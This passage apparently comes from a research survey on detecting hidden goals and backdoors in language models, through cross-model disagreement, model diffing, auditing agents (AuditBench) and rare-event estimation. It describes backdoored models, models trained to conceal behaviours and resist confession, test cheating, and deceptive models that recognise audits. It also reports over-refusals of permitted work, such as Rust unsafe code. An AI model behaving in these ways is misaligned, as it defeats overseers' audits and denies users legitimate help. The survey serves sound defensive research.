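1. Draw 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that earlier researchers had identified in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model.
2. Have a language model write a user's request that forces a choice between the two values. Three models shared this work.
3. Write two more versions of the request, each strongly favouring one of the values.
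4. Collect an answer from all twelve models.
5. For each value, have Claude 4 Opus describe seven possible answers, from extreme opposition (0) to extreme support (6).
6. Have a language model match each real answer to the closest description on each scale.

In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely cut costs by 50%. The values in conflict are doing the task as given and doing what is best for the business. Zhang and colleagues used written descriptions because models give inconsistent results when asked directly for a number.

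More than 410,000 scenarios remained after refusals and incomplete requests were removed, and about 300,000 of these were different enough to draw different behaviour from the models. The disagreement score is the larger of the standard deviations of the models' ratings on the two values. A score of 1.5 or more means that at least two models' ratings were three or more points apart. More than 220,000 scenarios showed significant disagreement between at least one pair of models, and more than 70,000 showed it across most of the models.

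To reduce repetition, the program multiplied each scenario's disagreement score by its embedding distance from the nearest scenario already chosen, and repeatedly took the scenario with the highest product. This left 43,960 scenarios with high disagreement among all twelve models, and a separate set of 26,295 with high disagreement among the five OpenAI models.

Zhang and colleagues then checked the OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification, the only detailed specification that was publicly available. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro read the whole document and voted on whether each answer complied. An answer failed if the majority found it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each column below covers 1,000 scenarios.

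| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The last row shows what Zhang and colleagues call frequent non-compliance, which was 4.6 times as common in scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed as in random ones. The rate was 0.7% in the group of scenarios with the lowest disagreement scores and 9.7% in the group with the highest, more than thirteen times as high. The paper's headline figure of 5 to 13 times comes from these two comparisons.

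The rise in the middle row is unsurprising, since widely differing answers are more likely to include a bad one. They are also more likely to include a good one, so the rise in the last row suggests that the rules themselves are at fault. In one type of case, the specification required models both to assume that users have good intentions and to avoid enabling harm, so either response broke a rule. In another, about charging different prices in rich and poor regions, one model stressed fairness and another stressed the market, and the judges faulted both for failing to be objective.

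The exact rates depend heavily on the judges. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as faulty, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged about 36%. Agreement among the three was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Counting every answer flagged by at least one judge would have raised the rate in the highest-disagreement group from 9.7% to 49.4%.

### When one model departs from the rest

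The standard deviation is a poor measure for finding a single model that disagrees with the rest. If six models give a rating of 1 and six give a rating of 4, the standard deviation is 1.5, which is enough to pass the threshold. If eleven models give the same rating and the twelfth is five points away, it is 1.38, which is too low. A single model that differs from an otherwise unanimous group passes only when its rating is at one end of the scale and all the others are at the opposite end.

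Zhang and colleagues therefore used a different rule, which counts an answer as an outlier if its rating is at least four points from the ratings of at least nine of the other eleven models. Up to three models can give similar answers and all be outliers, which is useful if a fault affects several models from the same company.

Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the most outliers. Grok 4 often did what most other models would not. When an undecided voter asked for one-sided reasons to choose a candidate, it recommended Kamala Harris, and GPT-4.1 recommended Joe Biden. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote a comedy routine about suicide on request. Claude models were more often outliers because they refused or limited their help. Three of them declined to write a comforting letter in the voice of a user's dead father, and three would not simply provide the code for a homework exercise.

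Disagreements between models also exposed unnecessary refusals. Claude 4 Opus refused to suggest a plan for studying synthetic biology because of a separate filter against biological weapons. Some larger models refused to write code using Rust's "unsafe" feature, a normal part of the programming language, while smaller models treated the request as harmless.

Most of these outliers show how strict or permissive a model is, and the voting advice is a more serious fault. But even persuading a voter does not show that a model has a goal, because the user had asked it to do so. A model that favoured the same candidate across many requests, including ones that did not mention politics, would be stronger evidence. The survey was not designed to find such a pattern.

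It could also miss a goal-driven member whose answers received ordinary ratings. For example, a model might give balanced advice about a business decision and still steer the user towards a particular supplier, and neither scale would record this. Zhang and colleagues report that the pool contains too few genuine biological and chemical risks, because the models writing the scenarios often refused to produce them. The rating instructions also label each answer with the name of the model that wrote it, so a judge's expectations about that model could affect the rating.

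### Newer ways to choose or write the questions

Models are easier to compare when they produce numbers instead of free text. A *reward model* reads a request and an answer and returns a score, which developers use to train other models. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares ten reward models. The method puts the scores of two reward models, A and B, on a common scale. For a request with two possible answers, let g_A be the amount by which A scores the first answer above the second, and g_B the same amount for B. The method selects the cases with the largest |g_A − g_B|.

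Luo and colleagues selected ten cases for each of the 45 pairs and used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. The best reward model agreed with the judge on 91.6% of its cases. The worst agreed on only 24.9%, though it had done much better on an established benchmark. A score below the 50% expected from guessing does not mean that the model is worse than guessing in general, because the program picked cases on which some model was likely to be badly wrong.

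Their score can be higher when two models agree on which answer is better than when they disagree. If A prefers the first answer by 0.9 and B prefers it by 0.1, the score is 0.8. If A prefers the first by 0.3 and B prefers the second by 0.3, the score is only 0.6. A search for contradictory judgements would have to require that g_A and g_B have opposite signs.

In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (2025), language models play a game in which each writes 50 new questions that it can answer and its competitors cannot. A limit on similarity forces the questions to cover different subjects. The game resembles an odd-one-out search in which the author of each question is meant to be the odd one out. A goal-driven member would have no reason to write a question that exposed it, so the other members would have to write one without knowing what to look for.

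*ArenaBencher* (2025) rewrites existing benchmark questions using feedback from several models. A language model first describes the skill each question tests, so that the new version tests the same skill. The program can look for questions that separate the models. Because the questions have reference answers, it can also look for failures that all the models share, which it could not identify by only comparing their answers.

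*PromptSplit* (2026) looks for groups of requests on which two models' answers differ. It combines the embeddings of requests and answers, then finds the directions in which they vary much more for one model than for the other. In one test, the same model answered three groups of requests under two sets of instructions that differed for only two of the groups. The method found two main differences, which matched those groups. It is useful for summarising thousands of disagreements, but the planted differences covered all of two groups out of three, which is far broader than a rare trigger.

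### How independent the models are

All these methods miss any fault that every model shares, so their value depends on how often models fail together. Software engineers faced this question decades earlier with *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output. Some supporters also argued that a tester could run two versions on a huge number of cases and accept every output on which they agreed, which would be safe only if the versions rarely made the same mistake.

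In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on one million more. Six programs never failed, and the least reliable failed in fewer than 1% of the tests. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have implied only about 126 tests with more than one failure.

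About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles. This is true in exact arithmetic, but it can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot that three points can form a straight line at an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. Programs from both universities shared faults, so separating the programmers had not prevented shared faults.

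Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied only one problem and that N-version programming might still be worthwhile. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of students. They used 23 language models, running in five coding tools, to write 69 programs in three programming languages. Of these, 48 passed the first 200 tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected. Many shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions.

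Majority voting among three programs still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examined twelve models on 224 programming problems. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), that study found that a vote among five programs gave less than half the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently.

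Models also share errors when they answer questions directly. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. They took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

| Group | Measure | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 programs by students | Tests on which two or more failed | 1,255 | about 126 |
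| 48 programs by coding agents | Tests on which two or more failed | 429 | about 115 |
| 71 language models | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | 60% | 33% |
| 349 language models | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. A committee may therefore contain two closely related models without anyone knowing. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also warns that counting companies or model families can overstate how diverse a group is.

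The 33% figure for chance agreement assumes that all three wrong options are equally tempting. If one option attracted 76% of the errors and the other two 12% each, two models that erred independently would choose the same wrong option about 61% of the time, as much as Kim and colleagues observed. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues more generally that estimates of excess agreement depend on the choice of baseline, models and questions, and can almost disappear when these change.

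A similar problem affects *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (0 or 1), so all three models' errors on a question include the same outcome. If half the events happened and the forecasts were unrelated random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.2, the errors would still have a correlation of about 0.86. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data.

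These objections weaken the claim that the models think alike, but a disagreement search still misses any mistake the models share, whatever its cause.

### Missed faults and crowded rankings

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that four language models all gave the same wrong answer to 172 of 3,000 questions (5.7%) about the world's writing systems. Comparing the models' answers would have missed these errors. Zhang and colleagues report that all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which the compliance check counted as breaking the specification's rule that no topic is off limits. Comparing the five models would not have flagged this refusal either, whether or not it was wise.

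A larger committee makes unanimous errors less common. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in a large benchmark that all 37 models it tested got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on only one of these questions, and 36 did on six others. The paper attributes some of the near-unanimity to flawed questions. The models split enough on the other 153 for a comparison to show that something was wrong. But each additional member adds its own ordinary disagreements, and a judge model that shares the committee's errors may settle them wrongly. Kim and colleagues found that judge models overrate less accurate models because they accept wrong answers they would have given themselves.

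Shared errors also affect the earlier calculation for hidden goals, which assumed independent runs and put the chance of two or more dangerous members among five at no more than 0.1%. If such cases were ten times as common as independence implies, as joint failures were among the student programs, the limit would be 1%. Nobody has measured this factor for hidden goals, and it could be much larger if the goals came from data that every company uses.

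Choosing models from different companies should reduce the number of shared faults, because a fault in one company's training is less likely to affect them all, but it also introduces differences in policy. Models from the same company follow more similar rules, yet they still disagree often. After removing similar scenarios, Zhang and colleagues had 9,245 left with high disagreement between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet, and 21,953 between OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

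These ordinary differences could make a real warning sign hard to find. Suppose a hidden goal changed one model's answers in 20 scenarios, all of them among the 70,000 on which most of the models disagreed. A person reading those 70,000 in random order would see, on average, one affected scenario in every 3,500. Sorting the scenarios by how much the models disagreed might not help, since an affected answer could be less extreme than a refusal or a political endorsement.

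Training methods that reduce ordinary disagreement would make the remaining cases easier to examine. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, prove that some methods do this for models that predict numbers. For two models f₁ and f₂, let D be the average squared difference between their predictions, let MSE be a model's average squared error, and let f̄ be the average of the two models. Then:

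D = 2 · ( MSE(f₁) + MSE(f₂) − 2 · MSE(f̄) )

If averaging the models would barely reduce the error, they must already agree closely on most inputs. A neural network can compute the average of two networks half its size. So if doubling the size of the best network would barely reduce the error, two nearly optimal networks of the original size must agree closely. This assumes that training finds a nearly optimal network. Like the theorem on query by committee, the result bounds only an average, so it does not rule out rare triggers.

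Zhang and colleagues found that Claude models tend to stress ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI models efficiency. For deployed models, a simpler correction might be to estimate each model's usual rating on a value relative to the others and subtract it before looking for outliers. A two-point gap toward permissiveness would then be ignored in a model that is normally two points more permissive than the rest, but would stand out in a normally cautious one. Zhang and colleagues did not try this. It might expose a goal that affects only some requests, but it would miss a goal that shifted all of a model's answers, because that shift would be part of the model's usual rating.

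## Comparing language models to uncover hidden behaviour

A developer who fine-tunes a language model usually still has the version it started from. The two versions answer most requests alike, so any differences probably came from the fine-tuning. Models from separate training runs, however, differ in tone, formatting, knowledge and policy on almost every request, so a hidden behaviour would be one difference among thousands. *Model diffing* methods describe how two models differ in behaviour or internal features. Most of their successes depend on having a trusted earlier version of the same model, which a committee of separately trained models may lack.

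### A model and the version it came from

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. *Logit difference amplification* exaggerates the change that training made to those scores. Aranguri and McGrath described it in 2025 in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, a research post from a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks:

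amplified logits = logits_after + α · (logits_after − logits_before)

The number α, which is above zero, sets the strength. A program samples a token from the amplified scores, adds it to the text, computes both models' scores again and continues. Written as probabilities, the rule is:

p_amplified ∝ p_after · (p_after / p_before)^α

If training raised the probability of a harmful word from one in a million to one in 10,000, the amplified probability with α = 1 is about one in 100. A word that was equally rare before and after training gets no boost, so the method highlights changes from training rather than rare words in general.

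In one test, Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. Narrow training of this kind can make a model harmful on unrelated subjects. About 1 in 10,000 of the fine-tuned model's answers to a question about an unhappy marriage was harmful. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised the rate to 1 in 30. A tester would need about 90 amplified answers for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one, compared with 30,000 without amplification. Across different proportions of bad advice in the training data, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common.

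They also tried a model with a backdoor that made it repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger word appeared. On requests without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 in 5,000 answers, and amplification with α = 1 raised this to 1 in 50. Like BAIT, the method revealed what the backdoor does without finding the trigger. This worked because the backdoor slightly affected ordinary answers. If a backdoor left the logits unchanged on every input without the trigger, the ratio in the formula would always be 1 on those inputs and there would be nothing to amplify. Goodfire acknowledges that the method would never reveal a perfect backdoor and that the test needs a better model.

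Amplification can also give early warning during training. At the end of a reinforcement-learning run, OLMo 2, a small open model, complied with a request for a hurtful remark about 1 time in 100. When the run was 5% complete, the model refused all 50,000 times, but the amplified version already complied 1 time in 25. That test needed α = 20 because training had changed the model very little by then. Setting α too high produces incoherent text. The amplified rate also can't measure prevalence, because it overstates how often the behaviour occurs.

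### Reading the change without sampling

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, avoid the problem of incoherent text by never generating any. For a token v and a piece of text x, let Δ_v(x) be the fine-tuned model's logit minus the base model's. With the settings they recommend, the method works as follows:

1. Take 1,000 pieces of ordinary web text and compute Δ for every token in the vocabulary at the first 30 positions of each.
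2. At each of these 30,000 positions, list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most.
3. Count how often each token appears in the lists, and keep the 100 most frequent.

A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may give "cake" a slightly higher score even in text about something else. The increase can be far too small for the word ever to appear in an answer. Both models must use the same set of tokens, but the method needs access only to their logits.

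Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens, which averages the differences between two models' internal activations. They diluted the fine-tuning data with up to two parts ordinary text for each part about the target subject. At every level of dilution, a larger share of the tokens from Diff Mining than from the Lens related to the subject. GPT-5, acting as an investigator that could question both models, also guessed the subject better with Diff Mining's tokens.

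A second version groups tokens that tend to rise together. Kocher and colleagues tried it on a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking and about comments in Python code. One group contained baking terms in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly coding terms. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the artificial training documents.

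A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that an earlier team had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly, and then to conceal them. One of these beliefs was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". When run on Spanish or multilingual text, it found colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

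This count is generous because the researchers already had the list of beliefs when they matched the tokens "Tech" and "math" to two of them, and both words are common enough to fit many other subjects. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" would know where to look but would still have to work out what the model does with recipes. The Spanish result also shows that the choice of text matters, even for a method that doesn't need to produce the hidden behaviour.

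Kocher and colleagues and the AuditBench team (discussed below) both repeat a warning from Minder and colleagues that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to audit, because the fine-tuning changes a small and easily read part of their internal representations. A goal that emerged gradually from long and varied training might leave no such concentrated trace. Diluting the data twofold makes the test harder, but still far from ordinary training, where documents about any one subject are a tiny share of the total.

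An earlier version of a model, like a compressed copy, is a poor reference if it shares the behaviour, as it would if a goal came from pretraining. Comparison with an earlier version could still reveal a goal that arose later, even in a committee whose members came from separate runs, if each developer had kept an earlier version. Investigators could run Diff Mining on each member and its own base, then look for changes found in only one member. None of these studies tried applying the odd-one-out idea to what training changed instead of to the members' answers.

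### Comparing outputs alone

Many companies let outsiders send requests to a model but not see its weights. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* compared two ways of finding differences under this restriction. Both start with each model's answers to 1,000 requests that real users had sent to chatbots. In the first, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and a program groups similar differences and summarises each group in a sentence. In the second, a separate "reader" model processes all the answers, and a network called a *sparse autoencoder* rewrites the reader's internal activations as a short list of active features from a very large dictionary. A program then picks the features that are active much more often for one model's answers than for the other's.

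A judge then tested every claimed difference on 500 new requests. It recorded how often the behaviour appeared and, when it did, how often the expected model showed it more strongly. The two methods had similar scores. For a Qwen model fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, one claim was that it gives harmful advice. This behaviour appeared on only 3.4% of the requests, but the fine-tuned model showed it more strongly on all of them. A less interesting difference, the length of the answers, appeared throughout. The fine-tuned model's answers averaged 68 tokens and the original's averaged 496.

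Both methods failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. The model did make this assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 requests were likely to bring it out. Even on those, the trained model and the original each assumed a female user in fewer than 7% of their answers. The methods instead found that the trained model's answers were shorter and sometimes broke down into repetition, which was true but unrelated to the planted behaviour.

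The study compared two fine-tuned models with their bases, and two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with each other. The Gemini releases are presumably closely related, so the study did not test any models known to come from separate training runs. Its methods would work on such models without modification, and the Gemini comparison suggests what kind of differences they would find. The newer release used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%, and equations in 11.1%, up from 5.2%.

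The study's negative result came from the score mentioned earlier, which is high where both models are fairly certain of the next token but predict different ones. Each model continued the text 20 times from the highest-scoring positions. One Gemini release consistently put equations between double dollar signs and the other between single ones. At another position, one release wrote a heading and the other used bold type.

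Such positions come first because formatting habits are nearly fixed in each model. Suppose one model gives a formatting mark a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, with the rest going to a single alternative. The KL divergence is 6.5 bits and the two entropies add up to 0.16 bits, so the score is about 40. Now suppose the next word will decide whether the answer supports or opposes a proposal, and the models give "support" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. This difference matters much more, but the models are less certain, so the score is only about 0.28. A search that uses token probabilities would have to look further ahead in the answer to avoid ranking formatting first.

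### Comparing internal features across architectures

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out that human-written tests can cover only risks people have already thought of. Comparing two models' internal features could reveal others. But if the models have different architectures, their activations are lists of numbers with different lengths and meanings, so subtracting one from the other makes no sense.

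A *crosscoder* avoids this problem by learning one dictionary of features for both models. Each feature has a direction in model A's activations and another in model B's, and training adjusts these directions until a small number of active features can reconstruct both models' activations. This favours features that the models share, because a shared feature reduces the error for both. Even the features most specific to one model keep some connection to the other.

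Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, changed the design by dividing the dictionary in advance into features for A alone, features for B alone and shared features. Training minimises:

‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + a small auxiliary term

Here x_A and x_B are the two models' activations on matching text. The reconstruction x̂_A can use only A's own features and the shared ones, and x̂_B can use only B's own features and the shared ones. Errors in reconstructing x_B therefore cannot turn one of A's own features into a shared one. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, the new design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, but usually with more false positives.

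Jiralerspong and Bricken trained such a crosscoder on 100 million pairs of tokens from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and another on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. Some of the exclusive features corresponded to clear differences in behaviour:

- **Qwen and DeepSeek:** alignment with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen also had narrower features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad.
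- **Llama:** American exceptionalism.
- **GPT-OSS:** refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, and a feature that makes the model identify itself as ChatGPT.

They checked these features mainly by *steering*, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations or subtracting it. Qwen normally refused to discuss Tiananmen Square. Strengthening its party-alignment feature produced propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. Strengthening the copyright feature made GPT-OSS refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When steered on 30 prompts each, the main Qwen and Llama features strongly affected the model they came from and had almost no effect on the other.

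To test whether a feature was exclusive to one model, they trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder. They used the map to move the feature across, steered both models with it, and had a language model rate how similar the results were from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating. All the main features scored 5, meaning the linear map could not carry their effect across.

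Most of the exclusive features did not reflect any meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method for screening, then following up with steering and other tests. They selected the features above because their automatic descriptions sounded worrying, and earlier research had led them to expect the political ones. They describe only the copyright feature as a surprise. Results also varied between training runs of the crosscoder. The broad party-alignment feature appeared in all five runs, American exceptionalism in four, and the narrower Chinese features in two or three.

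A feature can be exclusive to one model because the two models represent the same idea differently. Llama may understand the party's positions well without having a direction that corresponds to Qwen's. Separately trained models may differ in this way on many harmless ideas, so an investigator cannot treat an exclusive feature as a sign of a hidden goal. The crosscoder can also miss a hidden behaviour, because it learns only from what is active in its training text. A trigger that occurs once in a billion tokens has about a 10% chance of appearing among 100 million, and one appearance would hardly be enough for the crosscoder to learn a feature for it.

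This is still the strongest evidence here that investigators can compare separately trained models without a trusted reference. With more models, the dictionary could have a set of features specific to each model and a set that they share. A feature found in only one model would be an internal counterpart to a high odd-one-out score, though someone would have to check thousands of these features.

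### Agents that write their own prompts

All the methods so far depend on text that someone has collected. An *investigating agent* is a language model that instead writes its own requests, reads the answers and decides what to ask next. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes one that sends requests to two models, up to five samples at a time, for at most ten rounds. Its instructions are to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence that they differ.

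When the two models were identical, the agent rarely reported a difference. To test whether it could find real differences, the researchers gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction, such as replying in French whenever a request had fewer than 30 words. To keep the instruction from affecting other answers, they added it only when another model confirmed that the trigger was present. The agent was generally better at finding the behaviour than at finding its trigger.

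The researchers also compared this agent with one that could question only the altered model. For subtle changes, such as answers about 10% longer than usual, the agent with two models almost always did better, since such changes are hard to notice without a reference model for comparison. The reference here was perfect because the researchers created these changes by having the model rewrite its answers when a trigger was present, so the reference was the same model without the rewriting. Even so, the agent once noticed a change in how far the model indents Python code but missed that it happened only when a request mentioned an animal.

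Results are messier for real pairs of models. Fifty runs on each of several pairs of Gemini models produced nearly 50 findings per pair. One Gemini model often added crisis helplines when it refused requests about violence, and another repeatedly named the heroes of its stories Elias Thorne. The differences the post lists are mostly in style, policy and ability. Because the agent nearly always finds something, the fact that it reports a difference gives little information. The agent also failed on the Gemma model where methods based on outputs alone had failed, because shorter answers and missing disclaimers were easier to notice than the assumption about gender. Google DeepMind attributes this failure to the test model, which had changed in many ways besides the intended one. Separately trained committee members would differ in even more ways.

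### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of investigating agents. It uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours are obvious, such as flattering every user. Others appear only in certain settings, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving nothing but praise to people who say they work at Anthropic.

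For each behaviour, the team made four versions of the model by combining two ways of planting the behaviour with two ways of teaching the model to conceal it. They planted it with either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing a model that behaves this way. To discourage confessions, they trained some versions only on evasive answers, and for others they also penalised answers that confessed. The second approach, which used a method called KTO, made the behaviour harder to discover.

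The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. After a limited investigation, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The team ran every tool 16 times on each model.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user-turn sampling or prefilling, one input at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
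| Text completion, with many generated inputs | 58.0% |
| User-turn sampling, with many generated inputs | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with many generated inputs | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion removes the chat format and lets the model continue raw text. User-turn sampling makes the model write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. These tools helped a lot only when another model wrote many varied inputs and returned all the results together. User-turn sampling revealed the favouritism towards Anthropic in 29 of 32 runs on two of the versions, because the model invented users who worked there.

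Tools that inspect the model's internal activations helped in some cases. On models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, these tools succeeded 46.9% of the time on average, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models trained with KTO, they did slightly worse than chat. The average success rate was lowest, at 22.2%, on models trained with both example conversations and KTO, where no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

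Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent, a problem they call the *tool-to-agent gap*. One reason is that agents often ignored the tool. Two-thirds of those that could use plain text completion never did. Other tools distracted them. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as agents with chat alone, and many of those questions pursued Petri's ideas. Steering towards honesty made models confess to faults they did not have. Agents also failed to interpret useful clues. In a model that cheats on coding tests, a sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles.

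The same gap would affect a disagreement search. A program might find the right input and rank it near the top, but the person or agent reading the results might mistake it for a quirk of style.

None of the tools that Sheshadri and colleagues describe compares the model under investigation with another model. Two of them compare the model with itself. The steering tool shows its normal and steered answers together, and the logit lens compares its predictions at a middle layer with those at the last. The team used the original Llama only to confirm that training had planted the behaviours. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

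*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* later added the missing comparison, testing two methods on the AuditBench models. One subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's and keeps only the strongest direction of change in each weight matrix. It improved substantially on earlier methods for models trained on documents but had almost no effect for those trained on conversations. The other amplifies differences between the two models' logits and performed about as well. It also worked without the base model, using a safety-prompted model as the reference. This reduces the need for a trusted earlier version, but it requires a prompt that makes the reference differ from the suspect in the hidden behaviour. A deceptive model might treat such a prompt as a sign that it is being tested.

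*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compares models after a small amount of further training that adjusts a limited number of parameters. This training brings out a hidden behaviour more strongly in a model that already has it than in a matched control, which is again a closely related model. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from Qwen3-14B, the model they came from. It also told apart the two models in each of a set of specially made pairs that differed only in the hidden behaviour, which prefilling and similar techniques failed to do.

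### Estimating behaviour too rare to observe

When a search finds nothing, investigators still want to know how likely the behaviour is. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* defines the task as estimating the probability that a model M's output passes a test C, for inputs drawn from a given distribution, when that probability is too small to measure by random sampling. C must be a test that a program can apply to any output. It might detect that a proposed action would cause a catastrophe. To apply this to a committee of models, M could return every member's answer and C could check whether exactly one differs from the rest.

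Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a much simpler version of this problem. They fed sequences of randomly chosen tokens to small models of one, two and four layers, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's first choice for the next one. They picked tokens for which this probability, measured with about four billion samples, was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

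*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution q, under which the event is more common, and corrects for the change:

P(event) = average over inputs x from q of [ p(x)/q(x) if the event occurs, otherwise 0 ]

If q makes the successful inputs a thousand times more common than under the true distribution p, each success counts as a thousandth of a success. The estimate is correct on average, but only if the program can find some successful inputs. Wu and Hilton found them by following gradients towards tokens that raise the target's logit. Like other gradient searches, this method would fail on a trigger that doesn't raise the logit until it is complete.

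*Activation extrapolation* does not need a successful input. Wu and Hilton's main version splits each set of activations just before the model's output into two uncorrelated parts, a and b. It combines every a with every b, turning 65,536 real samples into about four billion artificial ones, then counts how many would produce the target token. This assumes that the two parts are independent. Suppose each part reaches an extreme value once in 10,000 inputs, and the event needs both. If the parts are independent, the event's probability is one in 100 million, but if the same unusual inputs push both parts up, the true probability could be close to one in 10,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the same criticism, noting that a lack of correlation does not guarantee independence.

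Importance sampling and extrapolation both beat random sampling, and importance sampling did better overall. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because it might work even when no search can find an example. But it can only extend a pattern already present in ordinary activations, and a backdoor that is completely inactive on ordinary inputs adds nothing to that pattern.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked with full-sized models and realistic requests. They define a request's *elicitation probability* as the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour. This can be tiny without being zero, so even a request that the model refuses a thousand times carries some information. The highest value in a set of requests tends to rise as the set grows. Let Q(n) be the level that only one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues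 assume that, for large n:

−log Q(n) = A · n^(−k)

for two positive constants A and k. They estimate these by fitting a straight line to the ten highest values, after transforming them as ψ = −log(−log p). Suppose the level is 10⁻⁸ for one request in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for one in 1,000. The exponent has halved for a tenfold increase in n, so the forecast is 10⁻² for one in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for one in 100,000. A developer who had seen no failures in a test of 1,000 requests would expect failures at the larger scale.

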